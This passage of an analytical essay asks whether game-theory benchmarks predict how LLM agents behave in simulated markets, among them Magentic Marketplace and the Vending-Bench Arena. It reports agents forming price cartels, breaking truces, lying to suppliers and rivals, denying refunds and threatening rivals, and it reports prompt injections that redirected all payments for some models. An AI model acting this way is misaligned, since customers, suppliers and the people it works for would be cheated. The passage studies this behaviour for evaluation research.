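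Bansal and colleagues report that, with perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum and beat the baseline that chooses at random among suitable businesses. Microsoft's blog post also lists GPT-4.1 as near-optimal, but alongside Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In both accounts, several models could question sellers, compare them and pay when they started with three good candidates. Much of what they lost under lexical search must therefore have come from writing queries, reading the results and deciding whom to contact.

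Qwen3-14B did badly in both conditions. It sometimes stopped before paying, and at other times bought from one business after another without clear criteria.

### More results, worse purchases

An agent could check a hundred restaurants where a person might check three. To test whether checking more options helps, the researchers kept lexical search but varied the number of results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare fell as the number of results increased. The table gives approximate totals from the blog post for 100 customers looking for restaurants. The optimum is about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

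| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about 8% |
| Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% |

The exact percentages come from the paper, and the two marked "about" are calculated from the rounded totals. For GPT-5 with 100 results, Microsoft gives 1,400 in the text of its post and about 1,100 in the chart. The paper's 44% is consistent with the chart. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its fall may be a poor guide to how it shops with more reasoning.

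GPT-4o rose from last of the five models to second, mainly because the others got much worse. If the best matches stay at the top of the list, a buyer loses nothing by ignoring everything after the third result. The extra options therefore hurt the agents only because the agents handled them badly.

The models did badly in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from about 5 messages per customer to more than 110, but did not make better purchases. Sonnet 4 sent about as many messages as before, 10 to 15, but many went to businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable sellers fill up the text a model has to keep track of and make the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor. They did not test these two explanations separately.

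### The advantage of the first proposal

Early proposals mattered so much because the agents rarely waited for later ones. Across the models that bought anything, the first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
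| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The advantage sometimes fell below the range of 10 to 30. When GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from about 15 purchases. If so, 6.7% represents a single purchase, and the exact size of the advantage is very uncertain. But the bias is too consistent across models to be due to chance.

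This bias towards options that arrive earlier is different from favouring the top of a list. In another test, the researchers put three identical businesses in different positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the third position 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. The stronger models could apparently weigh options that arrived together, but they did not wait for options that arrived later.

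Taking the first offer isn't necessarily expensive. If quick sellers charge no more than slow ones, a buyer that accepts the first offer with the right features will do as well, on average, as one that chooses at random among suitable businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini beat that baseline with perfect search, so they probably compared prices at least some of the time, perhaps by asking in text messages before any formal proposal. The larger danger is that sellers will notice that buyers take the first offer. A restaurant that wins orders by replying a second sooner has less reason to cut its prices or improve its food. The simulation could not show this happening because its sellers did not learn from one sale to the next.

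Published results for this testbed still seem to stop at the models of 2025. In a later talk at Microsoft, *Magentic Marketplace* (2026), Gagan Bansal again reported that 80% to 100% of agents took the first proposal, and he named GPT-5 and Sonnet 4. Researchers working on other tests now try to rule out this bias. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, first requires a model to pass a check for order effects. Otherwise, an agent that always takes the first hotel could seem to care about price whenever that hotel happened to be cheap. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge when its listing contains a given marketing cue, also reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first.

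### Businesses that lie to the buyer's agent

The researchers also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. Some descriptions claimed awards the business had never won, some included invented happy customers, and some spread fear about competitors. Others contained a hidden prompt injection, either a simple one or a stronger one that used emergency language.

| Model | False awards, reviews or warnings | Prompt injection |
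|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | False awards and reviews worked | Redirected all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | False awards and reviews worked | Redirected all payments |

A caption in Microsoft's blog post describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini. This may be a mistake for GPT-4o, since the chart above the caption includes GPT-4o but not GPT-4.1.

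GPT-4o coped best with 100 search results but lost every payment to a prompt injection, so a marketplace could not choose a safe buyer agent from its welfare score in an honest market. The researchers wrote the attacks in advance as fixed texts, so a model that resisted them might still fall for a seller that adjusts its story during the conversation.

### What a game would have predicted

A cooperation game measures whether a player will give something up to benefit someone else, and these buyers hardly ever faced that choice. When an agent found a suitable restaurant at a fair price, both sides gained from the sale. A generous seller could have taken a dollar off, but that would only have moved the dollar from seller to buyer. The serious mistakes were writing to restaurants that didn't serve flautas and failing to ask about live music, and we can't predict either from a cooperation rate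 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Bargaining games are closer to shopping, but they would not have ranked these models reliably. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin with 3 search results and probably lost to it with 100, so no single bargaining score could have ranked the two correctly in both cases. Rankings of sellers can also change, depending on the measure. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 11 models competed for customers. The best at winning customers, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, were often not the best at making a profit, such as Opus 4.6. Even the strongest earned less than a third of the profit that was possible with hindsight.

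Equilibrium theory would also have predicted the agents' behavior poorly. Messages in this market were free, so a buyer pursuing its payoff without error would have collected every useful offer before paying, but the agents usually stopped after one offer. To measure how much this reduced welfare, researchers could rerun the market and make buyers wait for all the proposals. If welfare with 100 results returned to its level with 3, early acceptance would be the main problem. Otherwise, the agents must be contacting the wrong businesses or losing track of what they have read.

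A bargaining game can measure early acceptance if it is designed to. In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a later Microsoft test, a buyer agent has up to ten rounds to bargain with one seller, always played by Gemini 3 Flash. The seller opens with a price above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer has to bargain it down to gain anything. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyers got almost none of the surplus.

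Microsoft also scored how often each buyer took the step a competent negotiator would have taken. In 95% of the negotiations, GPT-4.1 both followed a poor process and got a poor deal. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained more carefully but still got poor deals about 90% of the time. Explicit instructions to bargain hard for the user raised GPT-5.4's share of the surplus by 12 percentage points but barely helped GPT-4.1.

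GPT-4.1 is the only model in both of Microsoft's tests, so its results are close to a paired comparison, although the prompts differed and the model version may have too. It looked like a careless shopper in the bargaining test but was one of the best buyers in Magentic Marketplace. The number of sellers probably explains the difference. An agent can get a good deal without haggling if many sellers charge different prices and it chooses a cheap one, but it has to haggle to gain anything from a single seller that starts too high. A bargaining score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do in a market where competition between sellers has already lowered prices.

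### Markets where sellers gain by cheating

Magentic Marketplace gave cooperative models little chance to stand out, because its sellers had no particular reason to cheat and no agent remembered earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. Their results show that the games leave out skills that matter a lot to shoppers, but a cooperation score could still be useful in a market where honesty costs sellers money.

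Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market like that, with GPT-4o as both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers found out only after paying. A seller earned $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality item and $1 on an honestly advertised low-quality one. Passing off a low-quality item as high-quality earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4. In one version, the only protection was buyers' ratings. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. The deposit was $8 for goods advertised as high quality, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim. A seller caught cheating would lose the deposit, turning the $6 gain into a $2 loss.

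| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Counterfeit sales | 46 | 14 |
| Buyers' total utility | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |

With ratings alone, about 13% of sales were counterfeit. The payoffs favoured cheating every time, so GPT-4o was much more honest than equilibrium theory predicts. This resembles the high cooperation rates of older models in the prisoner's dilemma, though the results come from separate studies. Warrants made cheating unprofitable and reduced it to 3% of sales, a change in the direction theory predicts.

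The 13% may not hold for GPT-4o in other markets. Lei and colleagues also ran markets where sellers could message one another and were under financial pressure. With ratings alone, those markets had only 7 to 10 counterfeit sales per run. The researchers also questioned sellers before the sellers acted, and found that every one planned to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings would no longer hurt. Each condition had only five runs, and prices were fixed, so honest sellers could not compete by charging less.

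A more recent model behaved worse in a market for expert services. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for four experts and four customers. Each customer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and can't tell which. Solving it is worth 10 points to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and solves only small problems, and the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. If experts are honest and charge 3 and 7, customers pay 5 on average and gain 5, and experts gain 1. If experts always give the cheap treatment and charge 3, it works only half the time, so customers gain an average of 2, and experts still gain 1. Fraud then halves the total gain per customer from 6 points to 3, and competition leaves the experts no better off.

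When the agents met only once, most of these markets broke down unless the rules forced experts to solve the problem or the experts' instructions told them to value overall efficiency. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part, but the fraud continued. Customers paid attention to low prices but missed the incentives behind them. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had no consistent effect on welfare, though it had helped more reliably in experiments with people. Fraud became rare only when Erlei and Meub told the experts to care about fairness or efficiency, and most of the resulting gains went to the customers.

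In this market, an expert's willingness to give up a little money for the customer determined how well everyone did. Cooperation games are meant to measure this willingness. However, Erlei and Meub changed it through instructions. Their results therefore show that a model's disposition can matter in a market, but they don't show whether a game would have detected it beforehand.

Instructions also made a large difference among the newest models. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents that both buy and sell. Each market ran for 30 simulated days, then a different model controlled 20 of the agents for another week. The cheating rate below is the share of the tested sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised.

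| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit other traders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, sellers fairly rarely listed items they didn't own or overstated an item's condition, but all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Poor record-keeping, which no cooperation game tests, could explain this just as easily as greed. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although the instructions didn't tell sellers to make them.

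Tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when instructed to exploit others. The increase came mostly from selling items they never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings assuming that any buyer who inspected an item before confirming would notice a problem and refuse it. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under the exploitative ones, so cheating added little. They report sellers' earnings but not consumer welfare, so their results can't be compared directly with the losses in Magentic Marketplace.

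GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally reliable when no one told them to cheat, but they differed when someone did. The difference that matters most to anyone trading with them is how far each will go when its owner wants it to be dishonest, and a game played under neutral instructions could easily have missed this and given them the same score.

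## Rival sellers: pricing games and the Vending-Bench Arena

Sellers can cheat individual buyers, as in the markets for second-hand goods and expert services. They can also overcharge all buyers, without lying to any of them, by agreeing with their rivals to keep prices high. In pricing games, language models tend to arrive at high prices even when nobody asks them to collude. The Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending machines, tests how they behave when they can also write to each other, trade and break their promises.

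### Price competition as a social dilemma

Suppose two kiosks sell identical bottles of water, and customers buy wherever the water is cheaper. If both kiosks charge the same high price, they share the customers and both make a good profit. But either one could charge a cent less and get all the customers, so each has a reason to cut its price until little profit is left. Economists call this Bertrand competition. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both would do better by cooperating, but here their customers would pay higher prices as a result.

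In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. For example, two firms with no costs might face a price that starts at $12 and falls by $1 for each unit either firm produces.

| Units produced | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (both hold back) | $6.00 | $18.00 and $18.00 |
| 4 and 4 (Nash equilibrium) | $4.00 | $16.00 and $16.00 |
| 4.5 and 3 (one cheats) | $4.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

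A firm that cheats in this game earns an eighth more than it would by cooperating. In the Bertrand game, a kiosk that undercuts its rival roughly doubles its profit for the day, so the immediate temptation is much greater.

High prices can last when the same sellers compete every day, because each may expect that undercutting the others would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers never discuss prices, and a cartel if they make an explicit agreement.

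### High prices in the games

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. In each period, the copies saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and they could leave notes for themselves. They could not message each other, and their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices still settled above the Nash equilibrium. Prices were lower, but still above that equilibrium, when the prompt included a statement that undercutting a rival increases sales. The agents' written plans also included concerns about starting a price war.

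The two sellers' products differed, so the cheaper seller won some of its rival's customers but not all. This makes the game an easier test of an agreement than the two kiosks would be.

Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied language-model sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post prices and trade when their prices meet. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another, and some models colluded more readily than others. Pressure from authority figures, including oversight and demands for urgency, also affected how much they colluded. In a 2026 experiment with a Cournot game, language-model agents cooperated instead of reaching the Nash equilibrium. In the example above, that would mean each firm making fewer than 4 units.

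Based on these games, we should expect rival agents to reach high prices and keep them there, to collude more when they can talk, and to differ by model. We can learn little from the GPT-4 experiments about whether an agent will keep a promise to its rivals, because the two copies of GPT-4 had no way to make promises to each other.

### How the Arena works

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, built the Arena by adding competitors to a single-player test. In that test, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers write to ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that misses more than ten daily payments in a row is eliminated.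 A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, the models knew their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The models could also complain to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every complaint got the same automated reply, and management never intervened.

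Under the single-player prompt, the model's primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance over the year, at the end of which "you will be judged solely on your bank account balance". Arena models are also scored individually. TechRepublic describes the Arena's goal as making more money than the other models. That goal would matter because a seller that only wants to finish first gains nothing from a truce that enriches everyone equally.

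Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). This makes the Arena much more like the two kiosks than the game with GPT-4. A seller that undercuts its rivals by a cent can expect to take most of their customers, and a seller that keeps a promise that a rival breaks can lose nearly all its sales.

### A price agreement and a model that refused to join one

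Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its rivals in an early round. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* also reports that the model directed competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied doing so several simulated months later. When other agents badly needed stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

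This fits the forecast of high prices, but it also includes exploitation that a pricing game leaves out, because players in such a game can only choose a price or a quantity. A seller in the Arena can also mislead a rival about suppliers or sell it the stock it needs, so it can cooperate with the rival on price while exploiting it in other ways.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Vending-Bench Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, as Opus 4.6 had done. The article's source was a post by Sam Altman, who had an interest in the result because he runs OpenAI, the developer of GPT-5.5. But Andon Labs later described GPT-5.5 in much the same way, and found that in the June round it never accepted an invitation to collude.

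### Opus 4.8 and a truce that held

Opus 4.8 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the May round. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 colluded less than the previous Claude models, and found no sign of the deception towards suppliers and rivals that those models had shown. It still joined agreements to fix prices and divide the market. In one run, it considered whether rivals might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

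A 34% increase raises the price of a $2.00 drink to $2.68. If customers buy the same number of drinks, they pay the sellers 68 cents more for each one. Some customers will stop buying, and their loss doesn't benefit the sellers. Andon Labs reports balances and behaviour, not consumer welfare, so we can't tell how much these agreements cost buyers over a year.

This is the clearest example of what the pricing games predicted. The model also threatened rivals with a price war if they did not restore the agreed prices, and warned one that the rival had smaller reserves and would run out of money first. Such an explicit threat can support an agreement in the same way as the unstated risk of a price war in the GPT-4 game.

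Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, but Andon Labs found that it seemed more worried about being punished than about whether collusion was wrong. It rejected one joint price increase as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had cited ethics and integrity when it refused. If these written reasons reflect what drove the two models, real penalties would discourage Opus 4.8 from colluding, while Sonnet 4.5 might refuse even if no one would find out. The Arena's automated management replies did not test this.

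Opus 4.8 also did badly for reasons that had nothing to do with cooperation. It charged well above its rivals for Coke and would not lower the price when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. One run lost more than $9,000 on a membership scheme. A high price in the Arena can therefore come from poor judgment instead of collusion, and a chart of prices can't show which.

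Opus 4.8 did much better with its reasoning effort set to "High" than to "Max". Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's context window, so it had to compress its record of events more than twice as often and forgot more. A cartel member that forgets what it agreed to could break the agreement unintentionally.

### How much more Fable 5 colluded

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported five Arena runs with Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could control.

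Fable 5 finished behind both other models. GPT-5.5 may have gained from staying out of the cartels, because an outsider can undercut the cartel members' high prices and take their customers. Andon Labs did not test this explanation, but it follows from the rule that customers go to the cheapest machine.

Five runs are too few for a firm comparison, so Andon Labs also tested the two Claude models in other business simulations it uses internally.

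| Model | Runs with a cartel | Runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4 | 8 |

The difference, 75% of runs against 33%, suggests that Fable 5 is more collusive, but chance could also explain it. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to suggest an agreement and may explain part of the difference. Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high after adjusting for the total number of emails. If that rate is the share of emails about coordination, Fable 5 sent more than twelve times as many of them but formed cartels in only a little over twice as many runs. Most of the extra emails can't have led to a cartel in a new run, since a single agreement is enough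 for a run to count.

This is consistent with the finding from double auctions that communication increases collusion, but it's much weaker evidence. Agrawal and colleagues compared sellers who could communicate with sellers who could not, whereas Andon Labs compared two models that wrote different amounts and also differed in many other ways. Running the Arena with email switched off would be a better test.

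### The price floor in July

In the July round, Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia reports that Sol made the first proposal, asking the others not to sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. It argued that everyone would profit. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then complained to management about Opus 5 and asked for it to be fined or disqualified.

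To see whether Sol's move made sense, suppose the three machines sell a total of 30 bottles a day. (The 30 is invented, but it does not affect the result.) Suppose also that customers split equally among the machines when prices are the same, and otherwise all buy from the cheapest.

| What happens that day | Profit |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 each |
| One charges $2.14 and the others $2.15 | 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 for the cheapest, nothing for the others |
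| All three sell at cost | Nothing |

Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. It plays the same part as the probability of another round did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the agreement for good is worth

6.50 + 6.50δ + 6.50δ² + … = 6.50 / (1 − δ)

If breaking it leads to a permanent price war in which everyone sells at cost, the undercutter earns $19.20 once and then nothing. Keeping the floor is at least as good when

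6.50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 19.20, or δ ≥ 1 − 6.50 / 19.20 ≈ 0.66

With only two sellers, each would earn $9.75 a day from the agreement, and the threshold would fall to about 0.49. Each additional seller makes the agreement harder to maintain, because the agreed profits are split more ways while the reward for undercutting stays the same. Limited stock makes it easier to maintain. If the undercutter could sell only 20 bottles, it would earn $12.80, and the threshold with three sellers would also be about 0.49.

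Money earned late in the Arena counts as much towards the final balance as money earned early, so δ is close to 1 for most of the year. Two days of a full price war would wipe out Sol's extra $12.70 from the first day. On these assumptions, Sol should have kept its word, and the stable high price predicted from the pricing games would have been correct.

But Opus 5 only matched Sol's price instead of starting a full price war. If all three sellers had then stayed at $2.14, each would have earned $6.40 a day, ten cents less than under the agreement. Sol would have taken 127 days to lose what it had gained on the first day. Such a mild response gives a seller very little reason to keep a promise. The older GPT-4 would have been a more effective cartel member, because it defected for good after a single betrayal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

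When the truce broke, water at first became only one cent cheaper, which made almost no difference to customers. They would have gained much more if the sellers had kept undercutting each other, but the price would have to drop by one cent 64 times to fall from $2.14 to the cost of $1.50.

### A truce with a known last day

The calculation so far assumes there is always another day of trading. In the Arena, the agents know that trading stops after one year. On the last day, no seller has future profits to lose, so each does best by undercutting the others. The price then falls to cost, whatever happened before.

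Now take the day before. The sellers will compete on the last day anyway, so nobody can be rewarded tomorrow for keeping the price up today. They should therefore undercut on that day too. The same reasoning applies to the day before that, and so on back to the first day. Economists call this backward induction. It predicts that the truce will not hold for even a single day, although a price war would be costly for everyone. (Prices in whole cents also allow an equilibrium at $1.51, which this simple version leaves out.)

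In equilibrium theory, a price agreement can hold if the sellers treat the year as open-ended, but not if they reason back from its end. The agreement that held for Opus 4.8 fits the open-ended case better. Sol's immediate undercutting looks more like the other case, but it doesn't show that Sol reasoned back from the end of the year. Sol could have seen that its rivals were about to charge $2.15 and undercut them for an easy profit.

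Knowing when the truces ended would help to separate these explanations. If agents cooperate until the end is near, most breaches should come in the last weeks. Similarly, all the GPT-4o sellers in the market with warrants planned to exploit its final stage. If the breaches come soon after each agreement, the agents are probably using truces as bait.

### Who broke the most agreements

Over the six July runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every run. It tried to divide the market by product type and set minimum prices, while planning to undercut its rivals on the most profitable items. It also began selling stock wholesale and offered rivals discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted.

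These counts show that broken agreements were common, but not what share of its truces each model broke. A model that makes 30 truces and breaks 11 is more reliable than one that makes two and breaks both. To compare the three models fairly, we would also need the number of truces each model made and how long each truce lasted. The number of breaches may partly reflect how readily Opus 5 made deals.

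Opus 5 also treated its customers badly. It paid $8.54 in refunds across all six runs, while Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic. Sol still had the higher average balance. The refunds average about $1.42 per run for Opus 5 and $109 for Sol. If the two had similar numbers of valid claims, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 a little over $100 a year, which was probably not a major part of its profit.

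Like Fable 5, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal. At one point it noted that an agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards a similar agreement. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just presented Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can be more honest on average across many tests and still break promises when competing for profit. But a general honesty score was of little use in predicting what would happen in the Arena.

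### The September round without cartels

The latest results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), look very different from the earlier ones. Three new models played four Arena games, and none colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 took part in none in its four. A Fisher test gives a p-value of about 0.005, much stronger evidence of a difference than in the comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. But the two versions faced different rivals. Sol invited Opus 5 to join a cartel, while Opus 5.5 played against two models that also stayed out of cartels. Still, the thirty rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 considered the idea and turned it down. Four games can't rule out occasional collusion, because even a model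 that colluded in half of its games would avoid it in four straight games one time in 16.

Although collusion had ended, all three models deceived suppliers. In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for but not gotten. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

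Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Andon Labs may therefore have missed some false claims, but those it counted are unlikely to be simple lapses of memory.

A single cooperation score would not describe Opus 5.5 well. It refused to cooperate with rivals at customers' expense, but it also lied to suppliers to get lower prices. The refusal would probably count as low cooperation in a pricing game, while the lies might improve its score in a bargaining game. The games also might not distinguish a seller that refuses to join a cartel because it would harm customers from one that refuses because it wants to undercut everyone else.

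### Balances alone and against rivals

The $11,182 often quoted for Opus 5 is its average balance in the single-player test. It was a record at the time, but GPT-6 Astra has since beaten it with about $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* confirms that the headline score averages runs in which each model operates its own business for a year. Some reports treated the figure as an Arena result. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives it as the highest balance among the three competing models, and TechRepublic also says it came from competition. In the July Arena, Opus 5 averaged about $7,000 and came second to Sol.

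The table shows the average final balances of five models that Andon Labs measured both alone and in the Arena. The July Arena figures are approximate.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | $7,000 | −37% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $7,400 | −23% |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

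The single-player test and the Arena allow a paired comparison, although both are simulated markets and neither is a stylized game. Single-player results did not reliably predict the order of the leading models in the Arena, even though the two settings have the same products, suppliers and kind of work. The predicted order was wrong in April, when GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 despite a single-player average of $7,524 against $10,937, and in July, when Sol beat Opus 5. In September the model that made the most alone also won the Arena, but Opus 5.5 finished $164 ahead of Grok 4.7 after making about $1,300 less alone.

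Some of these reversals may be due to chance. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model in the original single-player test had some runs that went badly off course, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. One such run can change an average of four or six games by hundreds of dollars, so the gap of about $400 between Sol and Opus 5 is too small to show that Sol is the better competitor.

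The balances also give little sign that cartels made the sellers rich. The three September models, which did not collude, averaged $8,851, while the three July models, which repeatedly agreed on prices, averaged about $5,900. The September models may have been better at running a business, and Kimi K3's low balance of about $3,200 pulls down the July average. But if the agreements had kept prices high for most of the year, we might expect the July sellers to have lost less of their single-player income. Opus 5, the most active cartel member in July, lost the largest share of the five models in the table.

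### What the pricing games predicted correctly

The games correctly predicted that agents would look for ways to keep prices high without being told to collude. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all did so in the Arena. Models differed in the double auctions, and they differed again later, when GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 refused to collude. These results come from separate studies and match only in direction.

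The prediction that high prices would last was less accurate. One agreement held for Opus 4.8, at least by its own account, but the July models broke 14 truces in six runs. Undercutting was much more tempting in the Arena than in the game with GPT-4, because a price one cent lower could bring in nearly every customer. An agent that gave more weight to the next day's sales than to the rest of the year would find that hard to resist. The Arena also let agents make promises, and a dishonest seller can use a promise to learn when its rivals will charge a high price.

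The models' behaviour is harder to interpret because they are aware that they are in a simulation. Notes on a talk by Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, published by AI Engineer (2026), describe this as a basic ambiguity in the test. A model may break a truce because it would do the same in a real business, or because it believes nobody can get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was part of the simulation. The same doubt applies to stylized games, where the payoffs are points in a prompt, so results from the two settings might agree partly because neither seems real to the model. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of real shops and vending machines, where customers can lose money.

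None of the models in these Arena rounds seems to have a published score for the pricing, Cournot or double-auction games, or for the prisoner's dilemma. The closest results come from other simulated markets, where Opus 4.7 bargained well and Opus 4.6 was good at making a profit. Opus 4.7 also talked its Vending-Bench suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. These results reflect business skill and are weak evidence of whether a model would form a cartel or keep its word.

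Testing the models in a pricing game would be cheap, but the scores could go out of date quickly. Opus 5 joined a cartel in every game it played in July, but its successor, Opus 5.5, joined none two months later. Even a perfect forecast of Opus 5's behavior would have been wrong if applied to Opus 5.5.

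## Sharing a resource or a budget: commons games and team tasks

A truce between rival sellers harms their customers, but when agents share a fishery, a research budget or a computer, cooperation can benefit everyone who depends on the resource. The most direct test of whether games predict agents' behavior elsewhere also involves a shared resource. One research group ran 41 models through six games, then put the same models into teams that wrote scientific reports and paid for their work from one account. The researchers concluded that the games predicted how well the teams did, but their figures support a weaker claim.

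### How a shared lake runs out of fish

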